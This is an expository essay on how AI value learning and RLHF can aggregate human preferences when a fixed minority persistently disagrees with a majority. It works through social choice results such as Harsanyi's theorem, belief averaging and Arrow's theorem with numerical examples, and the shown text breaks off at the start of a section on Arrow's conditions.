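# Aggregating human values when a small, persistent minority disagrees with the majority

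## What a persistent minority is and why it matters for value learning

Value learning is the attempt to build an AI system's standard of good behaviour from evidence about what people value. The evidence comes from many people, who often disagree. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' differing preferences into one decision, has dealt with such disagreement since the 1950s, and political philosophers have done so for much longer. A small group that disagrees with the same large group every time is among the hardest cases in either field.

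Suppose 100 people must share one AI system, which needs a single answer to each of ten yes-or-no questions about its behaviour, such as whether to help with a certain kind of request or warn a third party of a danger. Ninety of the people want the same answers, and the other ten want the opposite answer to every question. If the developers follow the majority each time, the people in the minority never get their way.

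The ten are a persistent minority, a group whose members agree with one another and repeatedly lose to the same majority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* traces the problem to highly unified voting blocs and distinguishes it from the tyranny of the majority. The ninety may wish the ten well and try to treat them well, but the two groups never agree on what good treatment is. The entry holds that this can be highly oppressive even when nobody means to oppress. Most AI developers are presumably in the same position as the well-meaning ninety, so their good intentions do not remove the difficulty.

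### Shifting coalitions and fixed blocs

Losing a vote now and then is ordinary. To see how far the ten are from ordinary, suppose that 101 people (an odd number, to avoid ties) settle each question by majority and that each person votes by tossing a fair coin. In *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems*, Kirsch (2017) gives the rule that a voter's chance of being on the winning side is one half plus half the chance that her own vote decides the result. That happens only if the other hundred split fifty-fifty, which has about an 8% chance, so she wins about 54% of the time. Over ten questions she can expect five or six wins, and her chance of losing all ten is roughly 1 in 2,300. Some people lose each vote, but the group of losers changes from one question to the next.

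If ten of the 101 always vote alike while the other 91 still toss coins, the ten win about 85% of the time, because a small group that votes together can usually decide the outcome when everyone else is divided. Their win rate falls to zero only when the other 91 also vote as a bloc against them. A persistent minority therefore requires two blocs, and it keeps losing because the larger one votes together.

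Average success rates can hide a persistent minority. The average person wins 54% of the time in the coin-toss case, but 90% of the time when a fixed majority of 90 outvotes a minority of 10. Kirsch finds a milder increase, to about 75%, in a model where voters share a common leaning that varies from vote to vote. A developer who tracked only mean satisfaction would therefore prefer the population in which the same 10 people always lose.

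The arithmetic also bears on a familiar argument for majority rule, which the Stanford entry credits to the political scientist Douglas Rae. The argument is that, over the long run, majority rule gives each person the best chance of getting what she wants. It assumes that each person is equally likely to favour either option and doesn't know how often she will be in the minority, but the ten know exactly how often they will be.

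Giving every vote the same weight does not resolve a persistent minority's complaint. Ingham and Kolodny (2023), in *Is One More Powerful with Numbers on One's Side?*, imagine 2,000,001 white voters who back white supremacy in every plebiscite and 1,000,000 black voters who oppose it. The standard coin-toss measure of voting power assigns all of them the same power because, by design, it ignores who agrees with whom. Abizadeh (2021), in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, thinks members of the minority do have less power as individuals. Ingham and Kolodny doubt this, but both sides accept that the minority has a complaint despite having equal votes.

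### Four sources of lasting dissent

What the ten are owed depends partly on why they dissent. There are at least four possibilities.

People in a persistent minority may simply be making mistakes. Annotators, who judge or label a model's outputs for training, are often unreliable. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of work on annotator disagreement, cite a finding that annotators give inconsistent responses around 25% of the time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for such inconsistency in two collections of human ratings. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way of training a language model on people's judgements.) One annotator had scored an identical exchange, a "Hello" followed by a polite greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Asking more people, or asking the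 same people twice, can correct for random error. But random error is a poor explanation for a persistent minority because the errors are independent, so if ten people misclick on one question, a different ten will misclick on the next.

Retesting annotators does not expose systematic error. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive". Each will answer consistently, so someone has to rewrite the question to fix the misunderstanding. Filtering out inconsistent annotators to reduce noise can also change the collective verdict. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from one dataset, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistent annotators had given harm ratings about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Some of that gap could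 be a ceiling effect, since a person who rates nearly everything 100 has little room to contradict herself, and they leave open whether such filtering yields a better-trained model. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes a more careful method, which estimates a separate answer for each subpopulation. This removes individual slips but preserves a group's shared disagreement. It would presumably also preserve a misunderstanding that a whole group shares.

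Or the ten may have different tastes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, sorted the disagreements in preference datasets into ten categories and found that most came from underspecified tasks or from response style. This is evidence against the common assumption that disagreement is simple noise. When people disagree about how formal a reply should be, for example, nobody is wrong. Where tastes differ, the natural remedy is to give each person what she likes or, if that is impossible, to compromise or take turns.

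Disagreement based on moral conviction is harder to handle than disagreement about taste. Xu and Jurgens report evidence that moral values influence people's judgements of offensiveness more strongly than geographic or cultural background does, so such dissent can be a stable trait of the person that more data will not remove. Personalizing the system, which works for taste, often fails too, because somebody who thinks it wrong for an AI system to help with a certain act is not satisfied when the system declines to help her but helps everyone else. Nor is the majority right merely because it is larger. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that a developer cannot work out what an AI ought to do merely by studying what people do or believe, since people can be mistaken. He concludes that the task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection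 despite their different moral beliefs.

Finally, the ten may disagree with the ninety about facts, which have a right answer. For example, they may oppose a feature because they expect it to cause accidents. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem that supports majority voting on such questions. If 101 people each judge correctly 60% of the time, and judge independently, the majority is correct about 98% of the time. Under these assumptions, different people would dissent on each question, so two fixed blocs are a sign that the assumptions have failed. Ninety people who all rely on one source amount to one observation, and the ten may know something that the ninety have had no occasion to learn. The sensible response to factual dissent is to examine the evidence, because a proportional share of the answers would give the ten too much influence if they are wrong and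 too little if they are right.

In practice, the sources of disagreement mix, and a recorded choice between two answers does not show which source produced it. If ten people reject an answer about drug doses, some may think it is immoral, dangerous or badly phrased, and others may have misread it. A developer who wants to treat these four cases differently has to ask people further questions, and standard preference data seldom include their replies.

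### The vocabulary of aggregation

A preference ordering is a person's ranking of the options from best to worst. It does not show how strongly she prefers one option to another. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is for her, so differences between utilities can express intensity, the degree to which she cares. An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns many people's preferences into one ranking, one choice, or a set of probabilities over choices. Majority voting is one such rule, and using a different rule can change the result. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known voting rules produce three different winners from the same ballots.

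The least controversial requirement for an aggregation rule is the Pareto condition, under which the group's ranking must put one option above another if everyone prefers it. This doesn't help the ten, because people disagree on each of the ten questions and so the condition never applies. A rule that always follows the ninety satisfies it, and so does a rule that always follows the ten.

How strongly people care could change the result. Suppose each of the ninety cares one unit about a question and each of the ten cares twelve. The total at stake is 90 for the majority and 120 for the minority, so a rule that adds up utilities favours the minority. It does so whenever each minority member cares more than nine times as much as each majority member. But the sum makes sense only if a unit is the same size for both groups. Establishing that requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement about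 whether one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's loss, and no collection of preference orderings contains the information to make it.

### Where RLHF merges disagreement

RLHF has three steps. First, annotators see a prompt and two answers and pick the better one, many thousands of times. Next, developers fit a reward model, a function that scores every possible answer, so that the scores predict the annotators' choices as well as possible. Last, they train the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting behaviour.

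The merging happens mainly in the second step. The reward model gives each answer one score, regardless of who is asking or who judged it, so conflicting judgements must be combined into that score. In the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note that the usual justification treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy readings of a shared truth. Conitzer and colleagues call the outcome an implicit and "rather intransparent or flawed" form of aggregation. The fitting procedure determines how much the ten count, so no one has to decide it.

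According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers take a majority vote on each comparison before they fit the reward model. In the running example, this turns a split of 90 against 10 into an apparent consensus and leaves no trace of the ten in the data used to fit the reward model. In the third step, a small difference in score can shift a large share of the model's answers, so a slight tilt in the second step may become a strong one in the finished system. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) concludes that a single averaged objective systematically under-serves minority preference groups. This finding comes from controlled preference data with group boundaries fixed in advance, which limits how far it applies to commercial models.

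Someone must also choose the annotators before any feedback is collected. A group that is a minority among annotators can be a majority among the people who will live with the system. Fairly aggregating the views of unrepresentative annotators does not help the people left out. Constitutional AI, in which people write principles and a model gives feedback based on them, has the same problem because someone must still choose the principles.

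### Decisions that everyone must share

Much of this conflict would disappear if each person could have her own version of the system. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for this approach. Its strongest example is a user whose preferences on formality, level of detail and communication style are all in the minority. An averaged model fails her on all three, but a personalised model can avoid this without making the system worse for the majority.

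Personalisation works only when a choice affects no one but the person who makes it. Instructions for making a weapon can affect other people, and so can a filter that decides which posts a whole community can read. The ninety and the ten cannot both get what they want in these cases, so some standard must bind everyone. The Stanford entry calls this a collective decision, and only such decisions force aggregation. Personalisation itself depends on a collective decision, because somebody has to set the limits within which users may choose, and the ten may reject those limits.

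The ten questions in the running example are all shared in this sense, which excludes most differences of taste. Better measurement can correct much of the error. The difficult cases that remain are moral and factual dissent.

Several kinds of evidence bear on how to aggregate values when a persistent minority disagrees with the majority. Theorems establish, under their assumptions, which demands an aggregation rule can meet together. Whether those demands are worth making is a matter for philosophical argument. Mathematical analysis of RLHF shows what training on pooled preferences does to a minority under idealised conditions, and training experiments test whether real models behave that way and whether a different method does better. Voting records show what happens to minority protections once people adapt to them. AI systems built with public input provide the most direct evidence, but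 few exist so far.

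## Harsanyi's theorem and the weights it leaves open

A person's choices between gambles reveal information that her preference ordering doesn't. Suppose one of the ten is indifferent between two offers. One guarantees that her group wins the first question and loses the other nine. The other gives her group a 91% chance of winning all ten and a 9% chance of losing all ten. If we set her utility to 1 for winning everything and 0 for losing everything, then her utility for winning only the first question is 0.91.

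In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between gambles meet four conditions has utilities of this kind. The first three are that she can compare any two gambles, her comparisons never run in a circle, and a small enough change in the probabilities never reverses a strict preference. The fourth, independence, is that mixing two gambles with the same chance of the same third outcome does not change which she prefers. She then acts as if she were maximising expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so multiplying all her utilities by ten would describe the same preferences.

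In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), Harsanyi applied the same conditions to a society's ranking of gambles. The result is the best-known mathematical argument for adding up people's utilities.

### The theorem and its proof

Take n people and a fixed set of outcomes. A lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. Each person's ranking of the lotteries meets the four conditions, so a utility function represents it: u₁ for the first person, u₂ for the second, and so on. The aggregate ranking meets the four conditions too, so some function U represents it. The only link between the people and the aggregate is Pareto indifference: if every person is indifferent between two lotteries, the aggregate must be indifferent as well. It follows that there are fixed numbers a₁ to aₙ, and a constant b, such that for every lottery

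U = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b.

The constant doesn't affect any choice, so the aggregate can be treated as a weighted sum. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) restates the theorem for an artificial agent that serves several people, replacing lotteries with the futures that the agent's behaviour might bring about. He points out that the same weights must apply in every situation the agent is in.

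The proof starts with the list of expected utilities that a lottery gives the n people. If two lotteries have the same list, everyone is indifferent between them, so by Pareto indifference they have the same U. Hence U depends only on the list. When two lotteries are mixed half and half, each person's expected utility for the mixture is the average of her expected utilities for the two originals. U is also an expected utility, so its value for the mixture is the average of its two original values. The same holds for other proportions, with weighted averages. So U changes at a constant rate whenever the list moves along a straight line, which means that U is a weighted sum of the entries plus a constant. An aggregate that gave extra credit to whoever had the lowest entry would not change at a constant rate along every such line, so it would violate one of the assumptions.

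*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if an aggregate violates the Pareto principle only slightly, it is still close to a weighted sum.

### What the Pareto condition secures for the ten

Pareto indifference by itself allows negative weights. Pitis adopts this weak condition on purpose: if everyone but a sociopath is indifferent between two options, he wants the aggregate to be free to prefer the opposite of what the sociopath prefers. The same freedom would let a majority that regarded the ten as deviants count their losses as gains. (Harsanyi himself later argued for excluding hostile preferences.)

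A stronger condition removes this danger. The web page *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, which follows the economist John Weymark, lists the versions in order of strength. Under semistrong Pareto, if every person finds one lottery at least as good as another, the aggregate must rank it at least as high, and the weights can then be taken as zero or more. If a change benefited one person and left everyone else indifferent, a negative weight for her would make the aggregate count the change as a loss, although nobody objects. Strong Pareto adds that if at least one person strictly prefers a lottery and nobody prefers the other, the aggregate must rank it strictly higher. In the same example, her weight must then be above zero.

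Strong Pareto can constrain the aggregate even when two groups disagree on every question, because they can still agree about packages of answers. Suppose each of the ninety values winning each of ten questions at 0.1, while each of the ten values winning the first at 0.91 and each of the other nine at 0.01. Utilities add up across questions, so everyone has a total of 1 at stake. If the ten win only the first question instead of only the second and third, each of the ninety gains 0.1, because her side loses one question instead of two, and each of the ten gains 0.89. Everyone prefers this switch, so strong Pareto requires the aggregate to prefer it too.

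But no Pareto condition requires anyone to offer the ten either package. The majority's utility could have a weight of 1 and the minority's a weight of one millionth. The aggregate would still satisfy strong Pareto, because any positive weights do, however small, and the ninety would still win all ten questions. The wishes of the ten would decide a question only when the ninety were almost exactly indifferent.

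The ten are in an even weaker position if they also spread their concern evenly. Each group's gain is then an equal loss for the other, so no package or gamble is better for both, and even strong Pareto gives no basis for choosing between the two groups.

### Where the numbers ninety and ten come in

If ninety people share one utility function and ten share another, the aggregate simplifies to A times the majority's utility plus B times the minority's, where A and B are the groups' total weights. Everyone prefers an option exactly when both groups prefer it, however many people are in each. The theorem's Pareto conditions therefore put the same limits on A and B whatever the group sizes, and a ratio of nine to one needs some other justification.

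Deriving equal weights from the theorem takes two additional assumptions. The first is equal treatment, which requires that the aggregate stay the same if two people swap preferences. The second is interpersonal comparison, which fixes a common unit of utility. Without that unit, "equal weights" has no meaning, because a developer could multiply the utilities of each of the ten by ten, divide their weights by ten, and get the same aggregate. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) notes that the theorem cannot guarantee equal weights unless the scale of the utilities has meaning.

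*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) summarises a separate argument Harsanyi made for equal weights. A person must choose for a society without knowing which member she will be, and she gives each possibility the same probability. If she is neutral about risk, she maximises average utility. In the running example she has a 90% chance of being in the majority, so each group's weight in the average depends on its size. But to calculate that average she must already be able to compare a loss to one of the ten with a loss to one of the ninety on a single scale, and the argument doesn't provide that scale.

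Some popular uses of the theorem skip this step. The essay *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, written for readers interested in effective altruism, acknowledges that the theorem does not settle each person's weight. It then derives a corollary about "utility legions", under which a benefit to N people is N times as good as the same benefit to one person, so a large enough group outweighs every other consideration. The corollary assumes that the one person, and the benefit to her, is representative of the N. This amounts to assuming equal weights and a common unit, so anyone who accepts it for the ninety and the ten has already accepted the nine-to-one ratio.

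### How the choice of scale decides who wins

A common way to fix the unit is to assign utility 1 to each person's best outcome and 0 to her worst, and then add up the utilities. This method, which economists call relative utilitarianism, caps everyone's influence at the same level. It settles the running example as follows.

| Question | Stake of each of the 90 | Total for the 90 | Stake of each of the 10 | Total for the 10 | Winner |
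|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 9.0 | 0.91 | 9.1 | Minority |
| Each of the other nine | 0.1 | 9.0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | Majority |

The ten win the question that matters most to them because they care little about the rest. Each of them needs a stake of more than 0.9 in a question to beat a majority whose stakes are spread evenly, and no one's stakes can total more than 1, so the ten can win only one question. Small changes would reverse the result. With nine dissenters instead of ten, the minority could put at most 9 on a question, against 9.1 for the other ninety-one people. If the ninety cared a little more about the disputed question, at 0.12 each, their total would be 10.8, which exceeds the ten's maximum of 10.

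The protection in the last calculation could fail if people report their own utilities dishonestly. The ten have a reason to claim 0.91 on one question even if they care about several, and the ninety have a reason to respond by overstating their concern about the same question.

Now suppose the developers rescale utilities separately for each decision. On each question, a person's preferred answer gets 1 and the other answer gets 0. The totals are then 90 to 10 on all ten questions, so the minority loses every one. For yes-or-no questions, adding up utilities scaled this way is the same as majority voting.

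Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, give axioms for both methods. They start from Harsanyi's weighted sum and note that he did not identify the weights. They require the aggregate to obey the expected-utility conditions, satisfy strong Pareto and treat people anonymously. Two attractive conditions from Kenneth Arrow's work cannot both be added in full. The first is that preferences about options not on offer should have no influence, and the second is that removing an option from the menu should not change how the remaining ones compare. Weakening only the second leads to scaling by the menu, while weakening only the first leads to scaling over all possible alternatives.

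Peitler and Schlag's result needs at least 2n + 4 alternatives for n people. For a hundred people that is 204, and ten yes-or-no questions are enough, since they generate 1,024 packages of answers. The result also covers people with identical or directly opposed preferences, which are the cases that arise with a persistent minority. Peitler and Schlag observe that an earlier and better-known derivation of relative utilitarianism, by Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens, gives no representation in these cases.

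An example that Peitler and Schlag take from Pearce shows why the choice of scale matters. Five kindergarten children face two options. Under the first, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the second, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth recovers. If utilities are scaled using only these two options, the extra toy is worth a full unit to each of the four, so the toys outweigh the fifth child's life by four to one. If the scale also includes conceivable outcomes in which one of the other children dies instead, the extra toy is worth almost nothing and the fifth child's life almost a full unit, so the second option has the higher total.

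The wider scale is better here, but it gives power to whoever draws up the list of possible alternatives. Suppose an eleventh question is added that matters to each of the ten people in the minority as much as the first ten questions combined, and doesn't matter to the other ninety people at all. Rescaling then halves the minority's stakes in the original questions, so their total on the first question falls from 9.1 to 4.55. They win the new question, which nobody contests, but lose the first, which they had won before. Peitler and Schlag criticise a rival model for letting the planner choose the reference set, since the planner could then justify nearly any decision. Their own rules avoid this problem within a given setting, but somebody must still decide which alternatives the setting includes.

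Scaling each person's utilities to a range of 1 is a convention for comparing people, and it doesn't measure how much each has at stake. If the ten questions decide whether members of the minority can practise their religion, but affect only the tone of the system's replies for everyone else, each person still has exactly one unit at stake under this scaling.

### Do these utilities measure welfare?

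*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) divides the debate that followed Harsanyi's paper into disputes about the paper's ethical meaning, which involved Amartya Sen and Weymark among others, and disputes about distribution, which go back to Peter Diamond.

Sen and Weymark objected that the utilities in the theorem represent choices under risk, and that the four conditions don't make them measures of how well off people are. Suppose that, for each of two people, winning the first question alone would bring half of all the welfare at stake. One is neutral about risk, and the gamble test gives her a utility of 0.5. The other is cautious, so that her utility is the square root of her welfare, and the same test gives her about 0.71. Adding up utilities therefore counts the cautious woman's gain as about 40% larger, although by assumption both would gain the same amount of welfare.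 If everyone were cautious in this way, the theorem's sum of utilities would be a sum of square roots of welfare, which favours the badly off. Someone who rejects classical utilitarianism because it doesn't favour the badly off could therefore accept every step of the proof.

Defenders of Harsanyi reply that the gamble test does measure welfare. If a society's good is the sum of its members' welfare, and the theorem's assumptions hold, then the sum of welfares and the weighted sum of utilities must rank all outcomes identically. When people's fortunes can vary independently, that is possible only if each person's welfare is a straight-line function of her utility, because any curve would make the two rankings disagree somewhere. The reply is sound, but it assumes that welfares should be summed. A utilitarian can use it to choose a scale, but it gives nobody else a reason to become a utilitarian.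 For a developer, the figure of 0.91 is therefore good evidence of the risks that the ten would run to win the first question, but the claim that they have nine times as much to lose needs separate support.

Diamond's 1967 objection concerns fairness. One indivisible good must go to one of two people with equal claims. With equal weights, the aggregate ranks the two allocations equally. It must also rank a coin toss between them as equal to either one, because a mixture of two equally good lotteries is as good as each of them. Yet many people think the toss is better because it gives both claimants a chance. If they are right, a society's ranking should not satisfy independence, which the theorem assumes.

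The difficulty is greater for a persistent minority, because under a weighted sum some definite package always scores at least as well as any lottery over packages. Suppose 100 people care equally about a question and split 90 to 10. Following the majority yields 90 units of satisfaction, while drawing one person at random and following that person's preference yields 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 10 = 82 on average. The draw gives the ten a chance of winning, but its weighted sum is eight units lower.

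One answer to Diamond is to describe the outcomes more fully. Losing after a fair draw differs from losing because nobody considered you, and if people care about the difference, it belongs in their utilities. The coin toss then ranks higher without violating independence. But utilities now depend on the procedure, so we can no longer use the theorem as an independent guide to which procedure is fair. Another answer is that someone who thinks a toss is better than simply giving the good to the first person seems to have a reason to toss again whenever the first person wins. Diamond's supporters can respond that a claimant who has had her chance has no complaint left, but then the evaluation has to take the past into account. That seems a small concession when the same group keeps losing, since its complaint is about the past.

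### When the groups expect different things

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events, which excludes factual disagreements, such as one about the risk of accidents. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in 1979, and Philippe Mongin in 1995, showed that the Pareto condition leads to dictatorship if each person maximises expected utility using her own probabilities and the aggregate does so using its own. According to Brandl's summary of Mongin's version in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (2020), the aggregate must match one person's preferences unless everyone has the same beliefs or the same utility function.

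The Pareto condition makes the aggregate a weighted sum of people's expected utilities, each calculated with that person's own probabilities. The aggregate also applies a single set of probabilities to everyone's utilities. When people's utilities vary independently, these two descriptions agree only if the aggregate's probabilities equal those of every person with a weight above zero. Two people with different beliefs therefore cannot both have weights above zero. If each bloc counts as one person, the aggregate has to adopt either the ninety's outlook or the ten's, and the proof does not determine which.

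The problem remains when beliefs are vague. In *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, Nakamura (2026) studies people who regard many probability distributions as possible and some as more plausible than others. He proves that even if their views are very similar, somebody still gets a weight of zero unless there is one distribution that everyone ranks as most plausible.

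Mongin located the fault in the Pareto condition, which gives weight to "spurious unanimity", where people agree on a choice for reasons that contradict each other. In Brandl's example, a risky option leads to outcome a in one state of the world and outcome b in another, while a safe option always leads to c. The first person thinks the a-state is 90% likely and values a at 1, b at 0 and c at 0.9, so she is indifferent between the two options. The second thinks the b-state is 90% likely and values b at 1, a at 0 and c at 0.8, so he prefers the risky one. Nobody opposes the risky option, but each person accepts it only because they expect the outcome that the other values at 0. If they agreed on any probability for the a-state between 20% and 90%, both would prefer the safe option.

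Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed in 2004 that unanimity should bind the aggregate only where everyone assigns the same probabilities to the relevant events. They showed that the aggregate's utility is then a weighted sum of people's utilities, and its beliefs are a weighted average of people's beliefs. This result also leaves the weights open, for both utilities and beliefs. Brandl adds axioms that give everyone equal weight in both, with each person's utility scaled to a range of 1. If the ninety put the risk of an accident at 1% and the ten at 10%, the equal-weight average is 1.9%.

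Pivato and Tchouante (2024) explain in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* that averaging beliefs can go badly wrong when people know different things. Suppose that a feature is harmless in situations *a* and *b* and dangerous in *c*. One group has ruled out *a* and thinks *b* and *c* equally likely. Another has ruled out *b* and thinks *a* and *c* equally likely. Both put the danger at 50%, so the average does too. If both think the feature is worth that risk, even the restricted Pareto condition requires the aggregate to favour it. But if the groups pooled what they know, only *c* would remain and the danger would be certain.

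Franz Dietrich's 2021 alternative uses a geometric average, which multiplies probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. It handles this case correctly, because anything either group has ruled out gets probability zero. It is also consistent with the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of new evidence, whereas the ordinary average generally is not. In the accident example, though, geometric averaging with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gives a risk of about 1.3% instead of 1.9%, so the ten's higher estimate has less effect.

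Pivato and Tchouante conclude that one theorem should not settle both how to weigh people's interests, which is an ethical problem, and what to believe, which is a problem about evidence. They therefore apply a Pareto condition only to events on which people with very different beliefs nearly agree, such as the spin of a roulette wheel, and derive a weighted sum of utilities without constraining the aggregate's beliefs. A developer can then judge factual dissent on its evidence while still weighing the dissenters' interests.

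### Weights that follow successful predictions

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, keep the full Pareto condition and give up fixed weights. They consider an AI system that serves several people, its principals, who differ in beliefs as well as goals. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another, when each principal judges the policies by their own beliefs.

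In their main example, a robot must divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. A robot that gives their utilities equal fixed weights always halves the cake, so each expects 20. If it gives everything to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this arrangement, which is a bet on the colour, but no fixed pair of weights can produce it.

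Their general result is that a Pareto-optimal system starts with some set of weights and multiplies each principal's weight by the probability she had assigned to what the system has since observed. It also uses each principal's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves her. The system behaves as if the starting weights were the probabilities that each principal's picture of the world is true, and it updates them as evidence comes in. If the principals have the same beliefs, their weights all change by the same factor, so the relative weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem, which is a special case of this result.

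In the running example, the majority starts with a weight of 0.9 and the minority with 0.1. The system then makes ten observations, to each of which the majority had given a probability of 0.8 and the minority 0.5. The majority's weight becomes 0.9 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.0966, and the minority's becomes 0.1 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.0001, so the minority's share drops from 10% to roughly 0.1%. If the two probabilities had been swapped, the minority would have overtaken the majority after five observations and held about 92% of the weight after ten.

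Each group expects, based on its own beliefs, to gain from such a bet, and that is the only justification for the arrangement. It fails for a minority that never agreed to bet. The arrangement is also troubling when the dissent is moral, because a group that forecasts traffic or prices badly would lose its say over what the system may do to its members. Critch and Russell also stress the assumption that the principals know one another's beliefs and still disagree after taking them into account. Real groups seldom talk long enough to meet this assumption.

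Pitis adds the objection that a bargaining construction of this kind, by Desai and colleagues, gives the group a worse result when the system knows more than its principals. If the robot already knows that the cake is red, honouring the bet gives Alice 30 and Bob nothing, while halving the cake would give them a total of 40.

Fixed weights also fail when groups differ in patience, which is the subject of Pitis's own theorem. Suppose one question arises each day and everyone has an equal stake in it. The ninety value each day half as much as the day before it, and the ten value it nine-tenths as much. At today's valuation, the ninety have 90 units at stake on today's question and the ten have 10, but for the question four days from now the figures are about 5.6 and 6.6. The best plan therefore follows the ninety for the first four days and the ten after that. But a system that recalculates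 tomorrow with the same weights will again give the ninety the first four days. Every plan includes a turn for the minority, but a system that recalculates daily keeps postponing it and never reaches it.

Pitis proves that no aggregate can satisfy the expected-utility conditions, Pareto indifference and consistency over time if people may discount the future at whatever rates they like and each person's preferences affect the result. His remedy is to let rewards depend on what has already happened, which takes one extra parameter per objective. Such a system can keep a promise to a patient minority because it has a record of the promise.

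### How alignment writers have used the theorem

The theorem entered discussions of AI alignment as an argument that a well-designed system must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. A LessWrong post, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, applies this argument to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the proposal that an AI system should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The post assumes that every person and the system itself maximise expected utility, and that the system prefers whatever everyone prefers. If the system then maximises anything other than a weighted sum, it can make a choice that is bad for everyone in the population.

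If a coin toss would give one group a utility of 1 and the other 0, and a safe option would give both 0.45, everyone prefers the toss, because each group's expected utility from it is 0.5. A system that penalizes unequal outcomes heavily enough will choose the safe option against everyone's wishes. Maximin and the Nash product also favor the safe option if the system applies them to final outcomes. A defender of equality can reply that the losing group will bitterly regret the toss, and that a unanimous wish to gamble need not override this regret.

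The post addresses readers who object to summing utilities because of "utility monsters", beings who gain so much utility from everything that maximising the total means giving them all of it. Its argument does not fully answer this objection, because whether such a being exists depends on the unit in which its utility enters the sum, and the theorem does not fix that unit. For example, no one is a utility monster if everyone's utility is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The argument also assumes a fixed population with stable preferences that satisfy the expected-utility conditions, which real people's choices often violate.

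Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the approach more broadly. They argue that a rational agent need not obey expected-utility theory. If they are right, the aggregate need not have a utility function. They accept that people can sometimes compare gains and losses across persons, as when they weigh one person's inconvenience from wearing a mask against another's severe illness, but hold that each comparison needs a moral justification that utility theory cannot supply. This is consistent with the mathematics, in which the weights always come from an added assumption.

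Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also question whether preference data contain the right kind of preference. The theorem applies most naturally to what they call welfare preferences, which concern a person's own life, but annotators usually judge something else, such as whether an answer is harmful. If most annotators are insensitive to a form of discrimination, adding up their judgements gives a poor estimate of the harm to the people who suffer it, even if adding up everyone's welfare would be the right goal. This may be the most practical of the criticisms for a minority, because it applies however the developers set the weights.

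Their remaining objections are to building a single system that serves humanity's total preferences. They consider the necessary calculation intractable and doubt that any company able to build such a system would have an incentive to make it impartial. They prefer standards that the affected people could negotiate and accept. These objections don't refute the theorem, which concerns the form of a consistent aggregate, whether or not anyone can build one. But they do weaken the case for basing a design on it, because a developer who adopts a weighted sum still has to choose the weights, and could easily choose ones that favour the majority or itself.

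## Arrow's theorem and why it does not protect a fixed minority

Harsanyi's theorem starts from utilities, but preference data usually contain only comparisons between answers. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published the best-known result about combining people's rankings without utilities. Earlier writers had studied particular voting procedures, but Arrow started with properties that people might want in any procedure and asked which procedures have them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* describes. He proved that with three or more options, no procedure has them all. The theorem does not show, as some writers on AI have claimed, that aligning a system with a whole population is impossible. It also does little to protect the ten, because the difficulty Arrow identified does not arise when the same ninety people outvote the same ten.

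### Majorities that run in a circle

Suppose three people rank three answers from best to worst. Anna ranks them A, B, C; Ben ranks them B, C, A; and Carla ranks them C, A, B. Anna and Carla prefer A to B, Anna and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Carla prefer C to A. Whichever answer the three adopt, two of them prefer the same alternative. This is a Condorcet cycle, in which the majority preferences do not form a ranking even though each person's preferences do.

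Majority preferences also form a cycle in the 23-voter example from Conitzer and colleagues, where three voting rules pick three different winners. A beats B by 12 votes to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. One of the rules, ranked pairs, discards the narrowest majority, which leaves B first. The other two resolve the cycle differently, and nothing in the ballots shows which rule is right.

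### Arrow's five conditions

The theorem covers any procedure that takes one ranking from each of n people and returns a collective result. Here, x ≻ᵢ y means that person i strictly prefers x to y, x ≻ y means that the collective result puts x strictly above y, and x ≽ y means that it puts x at least as high as y.

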